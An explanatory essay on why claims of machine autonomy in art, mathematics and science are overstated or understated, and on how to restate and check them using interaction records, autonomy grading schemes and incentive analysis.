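# Why developers overstate or understate machine autonomy, and how to check their claims

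## What a claim of machine autonomy says

An autonomy claim is a statement about how much of a result a machine produced without human help. The simplest such claim is that the machine did it by itself. The result may be a painting, a tune, a proof or a discovery in chemistry, and the claimant may be an artist, a scientist, a developer or a company.

A claim that a machine did something on its own can mean that nobody touched the controls between start and finish, that nobody chose the task, that nobody supplied the method, or that nobody edited the result or picked it from several worse ones. Some listeners will also take it to mean that the machine intended to do what it did. The claimant can mean one of these things while the audience understands another, even if nobody says anything false.

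McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019), in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, follow the philosopher Margaret Boden in separating self-organisation, where a system runs and changes without outside control, from intentional autonomy, which involves beliefs, desires and free choice. They write that artists often credit their systems with intentional autonomy when only self-organisation is present. In their view, "an AI created this artwork" may be literally true of the image generators of the time and still attribute little more autonomy than "a word processor created a letter". In mathematics, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes a machine that discovers results that are interesting by its own standard from one that discovers results that are interesting to people. It adds that much depends on how much existing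 mathematics people give the machine at the start, which could be all of it or only the foundations.

### Where the human work enters

Suppose a composer writes a small program that produces eight-bar melodies, and a concert leaflet describes one of them as "composed by a computer".

The composer does much of her work before the program starts. She limits the program to the seven notes of C major, fixes the length and makes every melody end on C. She also picks 200 folk songs, counts how often each note follows each other note, and has the program choose its next note according to those counts. All of this is built-in knowledge, which means what people put into a system before a run, including the problem, the way of representing it, the rules and the data. A run is one execution of the system, from start to stop. If a listener admires how naturally the tune comes to rest, the composer deserves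 the credit for that, because the program could not end on any other note.

Scientific systems also inherit human choices. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy, since people define the problem for a predictive model, fix the form of its inputs and outputs, select its training data and decide what counts as success. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives an example from battery research, where a system searching for solid electrolytes may optimise how well a material conducts ions and ignore how easily anyone could manufacture or recycle it. The paper treats that priority as a human choice that the system inherits.

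The composer's program writes two bars at a time and then waits. After bar four the tune has stuck on a repeated G, so she deletes the bar, has the program write it again, and raises a setting that makes rare notes more likely. These are all interventions, a term that covers anything a person does during a run that changes its course or its output. Only watching the run would not count. People sometimes intervene even when they are trying not to. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, reports that its team aimed for maximum autonomy and still relied on human intervention at key points. The paper is too old to be a good guide to what systems can do now, but a team can still intervene more than it intended, however capable its system is.

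The composer runs the program 300 times, listens to every output and keeps one melody. This is selection, a person's choice of which outputs to keep, show or publish after the runs. The full number of attempts, here 300, is the denominator. A concert audience hears one good tune and can't tell whether the program needed 300 attempts or one. The composer also lengthens the final note before printing the score. That change is editing rather than selection, but it also happens after the run, and an honest account would mention it.

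People can do the work at the start and end of a project while machines do a good deal of the work in between. For *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), people selected problems about Banach spaces, which are studied in mathematical analysis, and AI agents attempted them. The human authors then chose which outputs to promote, checked the mathematics and references, and edited the text. They judge that several of the results could have supported papers of their own, so the agents' share was not trivial, even with the human work before and after the runs. The same is true of the machine's share in the composer's melody, since she did not write it note by note and might never have thought of it.

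Evidence about one of these places is little help in judging the other two. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI obtained most of the hundreds of mathematical results it released in October 2026 from a single prompt each. If so, people intervened little in those runs. But the number of prompts doesn't show who chose the problems or how many others the company tried without success.

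### Four questions that people run together

We can ask four questions about a machine's achievement: is the result correct, is it new, did the machine produce it unaided, and who should be named as its author or held responsible for it? The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. The composer's melody may be singable and in key, which is roughly what being correct means for a melody, and still repeat one of her 200 folk songs almost exactly. Or it may be new but owe a great deal to her interventions. Whose name goes on the score depends as much on custom, contract and law as on what the computer did.

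The answers can differ widely, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. This 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found working with the company's AI model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, without relying on expertise or persuasion.

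Volunteers checked the files within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof. So the proof is correct, but none of those tests could show who had which idea. A proof that one person typed out over thirty years would pass them just as well as one that a model produced overnight. The certificate uses the phrase "Alpöge's proof" and never mentions Claude. Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own checks on the same release and also reported no errors, credited both in his title, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

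Even on correctness, a computer check covers only the statement it was given. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean lets a user redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" something that merely looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. This is why the Riemann volunteers were so careful about the wording of the theorem.

Novelty is easier to establish for the solution to a famous open problem than for most other work. According to *Math after AI* (2026), mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to verify that a piece of work is both new and interesting. Music has no comparable list of open problems, so it is harder to verify that a melody is new.

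The best evidence so far of who did what is Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he set the plan of combining two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work to the right full-scale counterpart of that setting. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits the model with suggesting the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument, a suggestion he expects will astonish fellow mathematicians. By this account, the model did not work unaided, but it is also hard to describe the work as a person using a tool.

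A byline is weak evidence about who did the work, because authorship follows its own rules. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that most publishers accept the position of the Committee on Publication Ethics that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. That reasoning would hold even if a machine had done everything. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) similarly treats the author as the person who can answer for a text, not as its sole origin. Practice is less uniform. The technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question in geometry that OpenAI's model resolved in May 2026, names only "OpenAI" as its author. In 1984, the US Copyright Office listed the program Racter as an author of a book, though not as a party claiming the copyright. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) lists credit for a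 paper and responsibility for verifying it as separate unsettled questions, and it seems right to separate them.

### Measuring a claim against the record

An overstatement credits the machine with more than the record of the work supports, and an understatement credits it with less. The record includes anything that shows who did what, especially the interaction record, which is the saved prompts, outputs, edits and decisions. In the case of the 300 melodies, "composed by a computer" overstates the program's part. The composer would understate it if she told the audience that she wrote the tune herself "with some software", since the program chose nearly every note.

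The standard matters because many people judge such claims by their opinion of what machines can do. Someone who believes that machines never create anything will call every autonomy claim inflated. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* concedes that a sceptic can always describe a joint discovery as the work of humans using a tool, and no record could refute a view held in that way. An enthusiast can just as easily credit the same discovery to the machine.

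Opinions about what machines can do also go out of date. In April 2026 the same paper could still say that no AI was generally accepted to have made a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where the work is a search through a predetermined space. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists the famous open problems that AI systems have solved since then: the unit distance problem in May, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. A person judging a claim now usually needs to find out who did which part, since whether a machine can contribute is rarely the issue any more.

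An earlier, smaller case shows how the answer can differ for each part of the work. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how a system combining OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a program from Harmonic, produced a formal proof resolving Erdős Problem 728. Sothanaphan then turned the formal proof into a readable argument. "AI solved the problem" is a fair summary of most of the discovery, but it would be an overstatement as a description of the readable proof.

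Some researchers now record the division of work between human and machine as they go. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), an algebra paper written with the AI system Co-Scientist, includes a table of where its ideas came from. The human mathematician selected the central object and fixed the notation. A run of the system produced one criterion, which the mathematician corrected, streamlined and put in final form. The AI did not contribute to the numerical plots. The paper makes a correspondingly modest claim, which a reader can test line by line: the system supplied substantial material and several key proof ideas, but did not independently produce a complete paper.

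If nobody recorded what the machine did and what people did, the accurate statement is that nobody kept track. Any definite division of the credit goes beyond the evidence, whether it favors the machine or the people.

### Deceit, loose wording and disagreement

A claim can differ from the record without anyone lying. Deceit requires a claimant who knows what happened and tries to make others believe something else. Kretschmer describes a case from the reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The people who submitted one paper admitted that language models had written all of it and that they had never read it themselves. They wanted to see whether such papers could get past referees, and the experiment could work only if the referees did not know that models had written the paper.

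Loose wording is far more common, and it can overstate or understate AI's role in the same event. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, credits AI with the Riemann proof in the headline, but says in the opening sentence that Alpöge worked with Claude. Williams credits a mathematician in the headline and mentions Claude only in the text. Anyone who reads past either headline learns that both were involved, but plenty of people don't read that far. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, found many on social media who believed that AI alone had done it.

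Marcus's essay is an example of honest disagreement over what counts as help. He stresses the months of expert guidance, and he also counts Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over several years, among the things the result depended on. Someone else could accept all the same facts but consider Mathlib irrelevant, because mathematicians working without AI also rely on their predecessors and nobody gives them less credit for it. People can disagree in the same way about who counts as an author. *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions mathematicians who declined to sign the Leiden Declaration, a statement reserving authorship for humans, because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes be named as its author.

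Showing the claimant the record is a rough way to distinguish carelessness, disagreement over wording, and deception. A careless claimant corrects the claim, and one who disagrees accepts the facts but defends the wording. A deceiver has to dispute the record or hide it. Claimants can also be sincerely mistaken. Requarth (2026) warns in *Feels like thinking* that writers and scholars who insist an idea was their own may be unable to tell whether it came from the AI. Records made at the time are therefore more reliable than memory, even when the person is honest.

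To check an autonomy claim, a checker first restates it so that evidence could contradict it, and asks who gains if people believe it. The checker then looks at what people built into the machine, which outputs they threw away and how they helped during the run, and finds out whether the answer was already available. For claims that give the machine too little credit, the checker uses the same steps to see whether the human contribution has been exaggerated.

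## Restating a claim so that it can be tested

"AI discovered X" is hard to test because it leaves out what the machine started with, what it produced and what people did in between. Suppose a headline says an AI has discovered why certain chemicals cause mutations. The program may have proposed and run experiments, or it may have found a pattern in a table that chemists had already filled in. A chemist who doubts the headline doesn't know which claim to check, and evidence against one would not refute the other.

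Researchers in machine discovery faced this difficulty long before language models. Langley (1998), in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, points out that developers and users can influence a discovery program at several steps. Langley recommends this influence, which earlier writers had criticized, as the best way to use the software, and describes seven published discoveries and the part people played in each.

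The defence is persuasive, since human discoverers also build on other people's work. But we can fairly ask the claimant to list what the machine started with.

A later definition of a discovery task, in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024), makes that list easier to write. The inputs are scientific data, knowledge about the field, and a space of candidate categories, laws or models. The output is one or more candidates that describe or explain the data. Since the space is often too large to search completely, the program also needs a starting point, operations that turn one candidate into another, a way to tell good candidates from bad ones, and a rule for when to stop. A person may have made a choice about any of these.

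The headline about mutations has a real counterpart in 1996 research that Langley recounts. The researchers applied inductive logic programming, a technique that derives logical rules from examples, to 230 nitro compounds. One resulting rule links mutations to a particular kind of carbon atom attached in a six-membered aromatic ring. We can restate the headline as the claim that, given 230 nitro compounds and a way of describing their structure, the program found a rule that relates structure to mutation. A chemist can test this claim, which is false if the rule fails on those compounds, or if a researcher wrote the rule and the program only confirmed it. The claim is also much narrower than the headline, because it covers one group of compounds and leaves open who chose them.

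The restated claim also needs to describe the output precisely. "AI made a discovery about stars" could mean that a system sorted stars into classes by their infrared spectra, or that it produced a model that explains why stars have the spectra they do. Both are discoveries in Langley's sense.

This way of restating a claim works best for programs whose developers wrote down the space of candidates. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can completely list the model's inputs, which include a large and poorly known share of the published literature. More recent schemes put more weight on what people and machines did once the work began.

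### Grading autonomy and significance

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose one such scheme in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* and apply it to their own results. They work on Aletheia, a mathematical research agent from Google DeepMind. One part of Aletheia generates a solution, a second checks it for errors and a third revises it. This cycle repeats until the second part approves the solution or the attempts run out. Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose, so no proof checker certifies its answers.

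The scheme borrows the idea of levels from driving automation and gives every result a letter and a number. The letter stands for autonomy:

- H, primarily human: people produced the core mathematics, and the AI did minor or auxiliary work, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs that the human author could have supplied.
- C, collaboration: people and AI both contributed in an essential way.
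- A, essentially autonomous: the AI generated the core mathematics without any essential human intervention, though human authors still answer for the paper.

The number rates a result's mathematical significance, regardless of how the result was produced. A Level 0 result has negligible novelty and would suit an Olympiad or an exercise for doctoral students. A Level 1 result is new but too minor for a professional research paper. A reputable research journal would publish a Level 2 result, and one of the top five general mathematics journals would publish a Level 3 result. Level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

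The number in a grade such as A0 or A1 prevents a common kind of overstatement. Aletheia solved several problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database still listed as open. Without the number, the headline "AI autonomously solves problems that stood open for decades" would be defensible. Feng and colleagues grade three of these solutions A0 and one, to Erdős Problem 1051, A1. They explain that many of the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were difficult.

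The letters are less reliable than they look, because they can depend on what people could have done, which is much harder to check than what they did. One of the papers that Feng and colleagues grade H2 proves that a certain kind of algorithm runs quickly, and the proof depends on a bound from number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano had found a bound that was good enough. Aletheia then found an independent argument with a better bound than any person or other system had achieved, and the published paper uses it. The team still chose H because, they said, the AI's contributions were a minor part of the paper and the human authors could have supplied them. Perhaps they could have, and the algorithm didn't need the better bound, but no human had supplied it.

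Feng and colleagues would also grade a result H if a conversation with an AI led a mathematician to the key idea but the AI made no mathematical contribution of its own, even if the research would never have happened without that conversation. This is a reasonable way to describe who did the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the AI mattered.

Level 2 also covers nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones. Feng and colleagues made it broad to avoid arguments about how to rank human work, and they warn the public not to read A2 as a sign that AI matches human mathematicians. They had submitted their own Level 2 papers to journals when they assigned the grades, so the grades were predictions of what referees would accept.

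### What two interaction cards show

To support the letters, Feng and colleagues publish "human-AI interaction cards", which list the main steps of the work in order, mark each step as human or machine, and link to the raw prompts and outputs.

The card for their A2 paper concerns eigenweights, constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some examples but didn't know how to determine all of them. According to the card, a person asked Aletheia to compute the eigenweights for groups of type A, one family of groups. Aletheia returned a fully correct solution, and the card lists the four mathematical tools it used. The person then asked the same question about type C and later type D, and each time Aletheia gave a fully correct solution using a variant of the same tools. The card has no other human entries.

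A reader learns from the card that nobody suggested a method, corrected an argument, or sent Aletheia back to try again. Anyone who doubts this can check the transcripts for hints, which makes the card more useful than the letter A alone.

The card covers only three exchanges, but the project was longer. It started when someone submitted one family of eigenweights, whose answer Feng, Yun and Zhang already knew, to an internal set of test problems. No model could solve it at first. Results improved as the team allowed more computation, until an earlier DeepMind system found the right answer by an argument that the three mathematicians preferred to their own. The team gave Aletheia the general question only after that result. The card doesn't mention that they already had good reason to expect progress on it.

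The card also omits how often Aletheia ran and who decided that its solutions were "fully correct". People wrote the published paper, starting from Aletheia's outputs. Elsewhere, Feng and colleagues report that Gemini Deep Think, the system they built Aletheia on, failed on all three prompts with the same underlying model and a similar amount of computation. This suggests that Aletheia's human-designed cycle of generating, checking and revising contributed to its success. These facts don't contradict the grade, but they show that the paper's phrase "without any human intervention" is accurate for the three exchanges and too broad for the project.

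The card for a C2 paper on a generalised version of Erdős Problem 1051 has more human entries. The original problem, from a 1980 book by Erdős and Ronald Graham, involves products of two neighbouring terms of a sequence, *aₙaₙ₊₁*. The steps are as follows:

1. A person gave Aletheia the problem as the book states it, and Aletheia solved it.
2. People extended the result to products of any fixed number of consecutive terms and proved the extension. They then asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization".
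3. Gemini Deep Think proposed raising each term in the product to a power of its own. It offered informal reasons but no proof.
4. People generalised the theorem again by weakening one of its conditions. Where the theorem had required a quantity to grow beyond every bound and stay there, it now required only that the quantity keep returning to ever larger values. They also completed a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the results were the best possible.

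This card corrects the paper's introduction, which credits the team's model with driving the generalisation. According to the card, people took the first and last steps towards a general theorem and supplied the proof. Deep Think, not Aletheia, suggested the step in between. One could defend "drove" because Aletheia's solution started the work, but a reader can check only the more specific claim that a model "proposed one of three extensions, without proof".

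There is reason to be careful with this card too. Feng and colleagues say the cards suit interactions clean enough to summarise, but when they tried to repeat their experiments with another system, they found the interaction behind this paper too messy to replicate exactly. Somebody therefore chose which parts of a longer exchange to put on the card, and a reader needs the transcripts to judge that choice.

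Cards can also contain small errors. The paper's third card, for Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo's work on networks, attributes the first solution to Gemini 3 Deep Think, while the main text attributes it to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The card also omits that Lee and Seo gave their harder question to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Someone trying to reproduce the work or judge how dependable these models are would need both facts.

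### Rating each stage separately

A single-letter rating averages over very different kinds of work. Tian and Narayanan (2026) avoid this in *From Formulation to Articulation* by rating each stage of a project separately. They rate verification on two scales, because checking an argument is different from checking a computation. They write about information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, but their stages would fit most of mathematics.

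| Stage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0: people supply a specific problem. F-1: the AI proposes a reformulation or subproblem that changes the direction of the research. F-2: the AI finds the question, with only broad guidance, and explains why it is new and significant. |
| Solution | S-0: direct prompting. S-1: a sustained exchange between people and AI. S-2: an automated process with tools, evaluators or several agents. |
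| Verification of the reasoning | A-0: nobody has checked all of it. A-1: the authors or their collaborators have. A-2: an independent expert has. A-3: a proof assistant has. |
| Verification of computations | N-0: the proof does not depend on any. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: an independently repeated or formally verified certificate. |
| Articulation | T-0: the AI writes the final account. T-1: the authors revise an AI draft. T-2: people construct or substantially reorganise the account. |

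The letter A means "analytical" here and has nothing to do with the A for autonomy in the Aletheia scheme.

The single letters conceal that the "autonomous" Google DeepMind paper, on eigenweights, had less AI involvement in choosing its question than the "collaborative" one, the generalised Erdős paper. People posed the eigenweights question in full, so its formulation is F-0. In the Erdős paper, a model proposed a new form of the theorem, which probably makes its formulation F-1. The order reverses at the solution stage, where Aletheia worked through an automated cycle on the eigenweights (S-2) and people did much of the mathematics in the Erdős paper (S-1).

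Tian and Narayanan point out that a single prompt may follow a lot of human work on making the question precise. An automated process can also hide human work, because somebody has to design the search and the evaluators. The S levels describe how people and the machine interacted, and don't form a scale from less to more autonomous.

Tian and Narayanan's scheme is strictest about verification. Suppose a proof reduces a theorem to a finite computation, and a program then carries out the computation and certifies the answer. If nobody has checked the reduction, the theorem remains provisional however good the certificate is. For a paper to reach A-1, its authors or their collaborators must have checked or reconstructed the whole argument, and accepting responsibility for the paper isn't enough. On the eigenweights card, "fully correct" appears without the name of a checker, so A-1* would be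 a fair rating. The asterisk marks a rating that Tian and Narayanan have inferred from context.

Under this scheme, a lemma that an AI supplied still counts as the AI's after people have checked every line. The rule guards against understating the AI's role as well as overstating it, since a scientist who spends a week checking a machine's proof may feel that it is partly their own.

Tian and Narayanan want authors, where possible, to describe particular components, such as a lemma, a construction or a counterexample, instead of the paper as a whole. A five-line lemma may deserve prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle. When people and AI have exchanged ideas for weeks, the components may be impossible to separate, and authors can then only describe the roles of the people and the AI across the whole paper.

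Neither the stages nor the cards record how many problems were attempted, so a team could try a thousand, solve one and report excellent ratings for it. Feng and colleagues do publish Aletheia's failures on the Erdős problems, but in another part of their paper. Tian and Narayanan also decline to rate importance, so a reader of their stages also needs the significance number from the Aletheia scheme, or something like it.

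Laboratory science raises further questions because a person or machine has to handle the materials. King distinguishes four kinds of system. An AI scientific assistant supports people who direct it closely. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out research on a computer. A self-driving laboratory chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments within a defined area. An AI Scientist forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them based on the results, "with a specified degree of autonomy". These names describe what a system can do, but a claim about one result also needs to include how the system was used, since a laboratory might use an AI Scientist as an assistant on a given day.

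King writes that Adam, his best-known system, a robot for research on yeast genetics, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through cycles of forming hypotheses, selecting experiments, performing them and interpreting the results. This claim is more testable than most because each step can be checked separately. For example, the robot's records could show whether Adam or a person selected an experiment. The claim leaves open who wrote the background biology that Adam held in logical form, and who decided what kinds of hypothesis it could consider. Testing whether Adam was the first would also require evidence about every earlier machine.

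King asks that AI Scientists come with complete provenance, a record of where everything in a result came from. In a laboratory, that record would have to connect the published conclusion to particular measurements and identify who or what chose and carried out each experiment. An interaction card of prompts and answers would miss most of this.

### What a percentage measures

A claimant can avoid this detail by giving a number, as in "AI did 90% of the work". Tian and Narayanan advise authors not to divide a result between human and machine in this way. Such a number has no stable meaning until someone specifies what it measures, because time, text, proof steps, originality and importance can all give different answers. Contributions also depend on one another. A person may simplify a problem so that an AI can prove a lemma, which then lets the person finish the proof. Neither would have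 reached the result alone, so it is unclear what a share of it would be.

The answers can differ widely. In a hypothetical project, an engineer and an AI system spend a week writing a program that schedules hospital shifts, and they keep a complete log.

| What the log counts | AI | Engineer | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the finished program | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Hours of work | 20 | 20 | 50% |
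| Recorded decisions | 2 | 18 | 10% |

All three percentages are accurate, but a company selling the AI system might prefer to cite the first, and an engineer asking for a raise might prefer the last.

Each figure also depends on what we choose to count. The AI wrote 9,000 lines, and the engineer threw most of them away. If we count every line written, and the engineer discarded none of their own, the AI's share rises from 90% to about 98% because the code that was thrown away now counts toward it. If the engineer runs a second copy of the AI for the same 20 hours, the AI's share of the hours rises from 50% to 67%, even if the second copy contributes nothing. The engineer's 18 decisions include which hospital rules the program must obey and when it is safe to use. If the log had also recorded 180 small choices by the AI, such as what to name a variable, the AI's share of the decisions would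 be 182 of 200, or 91%.

Counting decisions also gives each one equal weight, even though one of the AI's two original decisions may have been the idea that made the scheduler work. A hospital would learn more from the sentence "the AI proposed the scheduling method, and the engineer set the rules and approved the result" than from any of the percentages.

Some percentages that sound like shares of the work measure something else. If a company reports that its AI completes 40% of the research tasks that staff give it, the figure is a success rate. The staff chose which tasks to hand over, and they may have kept the difficult ones. An AI with that success rate could be doing 2% of the company's research or most of it.

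A company might also report that AI "led" 30% of its projects. That figure depends on what "led" means and on who applied the definition. If the company asked one of its own AI models to rate the projects, a checker should ask whether people rated a sample of them without seeing the model's ratings, and how often their ratings matched the model's. The checker should also ask whether the 30% is a share of projects, hours or money, since one large project can take more time or money than twenty small ones.

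Tian and Narayanan call percentage splits unnecessary, which seems right for a research paper. A company has a better case for using them to track changes in its own work. If the AI's share of finished lines rises from 40% to 90% in a year, and the company counts the same way throughout, something about how its engineers work has changed, but the percentage doesn't measure how much the engineers contributed.

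### A template for the restated claim

The schemes above, together with the questions they leave out, fit into a short form:

> [System and version] produced [the specific result or component] from [the problem, data, knowledge and rules that people supplied]. During the run, [people] did [each intervention, or nothing]. They chose this result from [number] attempts and then made [these changes]. [Person or tool] checked [which parts] by [method]. [Person or body] judged the result to be new and of [this significance]. The evidence is [records], and [these points] are inferred or unknown.

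For the eigenweights paper, the form might read: "Aletheia, running on a Gemini model from November 2025, produced the mathematical argument for groups of types A, C and D, starting from a question that Feng, Yun and Zhang had left open. During the runs, people asked three questions and gave no other help. They then wrote the paper. The Google DeepMind team judged the solutions correct and good enough to publish. The evidence is the card and the transcripts. The card does not give the number of attempts or name the person who checked the proofs."

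## Who gains from overstating and who from understating

Even a carefully restated claim has gaps. The eigenweights card, for example, doesn't give the number of attempts. A checker rarely has time to pursue every gap, so it helps to work out first what the claimant would gain if people credited the machine with too much autonomy or too little. That depends on the audience. A songwriter who generated most of a song with AI has reason to play down the AI's role to a prize jury and play it up to a technology magazine.

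### Reasons to credit the machine with too much

Publicity is the most obvious reason to overstate AI's autonomy, for mathematicians as well as developers. Feng and colleagues think that AI's proponents have clear incentives to exaggerate what it can do in mathematics. They also describe a "somewhat perverse incentive" for mathematicians to overstate AI's part in their own work, because this brings far more attention. A mathematician who does this gives away credit, but part of the credit for a result that newspapers cover may be worth more than full credit for one that only a few dozen specialists read. Feng and colleagues offer no figures, but the use of AI to attract attention was among the concerns that came up when they consulted mathematicians outside their team. They add that only a handful of people may be able to judge a given result, which lets exaggerations spread unchecked.

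Buyers and investors pay for autonomy because it replaces wages. Suppose two companies each charge a dollar to enter an invoice into a customer's accounts. The first company's software does everything for 5 cents. The second company's software makes so many mistakes that staff have to correct most of the entries, which raises the cost to 70 cents. Customers of either company see only a finished entry. On a million invoices a month, the first company keeps $950,000 and the second $300,000, and the second must hire more people as it grows. An investor who hasn't seen the wage bill might value the two alike, so the second company gains a great deal by calling its service fully automatic. In the art market, the machine's supposed independence can itself attract buyers, as it did for the Belamy portrait that Christie's sold in 2018.

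Some claims of autonomy benefit a whole field of research. Computational creativity is the branch of AI concerned with programs that paint, write or compose. Its aim, according to Colton, Cook and colleagues in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, is to build software that people take seriously as independently creative. The definition they cite makes the judgement of "unbiased observers" the test of success, so researchers can make progress by improving a program or by changing what people think of it. Colton and colleagues recommend that programs "frame" their work, first with titles, then with commentaries on how they made it, and later with stories about the process that may include fictions. Their motive is reasonable, since they think many people are biased against anything a computer makes. An accurate commentary would also help a checker, but a fictional one would not, and a gallery visitor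 may be unable to tell which kind they are reading. A checker should therefore treat the commentary as part of the artwork and look elsewhere for a record of how the work was made.

Developers also gain from being first. King's claim that the robot Adam was the first machine of its kind is worth more, to King and to the field, than a claim to have built the third. Whether a machine was first often depends on how one defines autonomy, so a claimant gains from a definition that excludes every earlier machine but includes their own.

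Overstating a machine's independence can also shift blame away from its owner. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot told Moffatt to apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week of the first purchase, and Air Canada refused to pay.

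Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That was Rivers's interpretation, and the airline's argument would have applied equally to a human agent. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The sum is small, but an airline that won this argument could use it against every customer its chatbot misled. Air Canada also didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, which is the first thing to ask for when an owner blames a machine.

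### Reasons to credit the machine with too little

Copyright and patent law in many countries protect only what a person created or invented, so anyone who wants to own a result has reason to overstate the human contribution. Prize rules can create the same incentive. In 2023 the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, limited eligibility to human creators and required a meaningful human contribution to any work that also contains AI material. A musician who wrote one line of a generated song therefore has reason to exaggerate that line's importance.

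The publishers' rule against AI authors can make a byline understate the machine's part even when the claimant is candid. Feng and colleagues openly follow the same rule on principle. Only people sign the Aletheia papers, even where the AI's contribution would traditionally have earned a human colleague co-authorship. Someone who saw only the byline of the eigenweights paper would credit Tony Feng with mathematics that Aletheia produced.

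Professional pride is harder to document because it leaves no contract or invoice. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* offers some evidence from two experiments in which people made pictures with an AI image generator under different disclosure rules. People who expect to disclose their use of AI fear that audiences will overlook their creative contribution, and they change how they work with the generator. A disclosure rule can therefore change the work as well as how people describe it, so a checker who compares projects from before and after such a rule should not attribute every difference to greater candour.

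Other rules apply only when no person is involved. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are "based solely on automated processing". Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applications and a clerk confirms 400 rejections in an eight-hour shift, spending a little over a minute on each. The restriction doesn't apply if the clerk makes the decisions, so the bank gains by describing the clerk as the decision-maker. A checker could ask how often the clerk has overruled the software.

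### What an AI label costs

Many people understate AI's part in their work because they expect audiences to dislike AI involvement. Researchers can measure this dislike by asking people to rate the same work and changing only what they say about who made it. Any difference in the ratings then comes from that description.

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people rated writing. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and found that disclosure consistently lowered ratings. The team registered its plans before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports an average drop of 6.2%, so a poem that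 would score 5.0 under a person's name scores about 4.7 under an AI's. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a single experiment. The team tried to reduce it, for example by presenting the AI as more human, but nothing worked reliably.

In a later experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories from competitions held between 2018 and 2022. Ratings fell by about 0.39 points when the label named an AI as the author, and by the same amount when it named a person who had used AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages in a preregistered experiment with 547 people. If readers mark a writer down as much for using a little AI as for using a lot, the writer has a strong reason to hide any use of it, but much less to gain by playing down use they have already admitted.

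*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a small experiment, found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. The AI model Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each of the 254 people in the analysis read one of them, labelled as the work of a person, labelled as the work of an AI, or without a label. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a difference of about 4% that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to detect a penalty of the size that Raj and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible. Dislike of AI doesn't fully explain the scores, however, since the unlabelled stories scored lowest, at 4.37.

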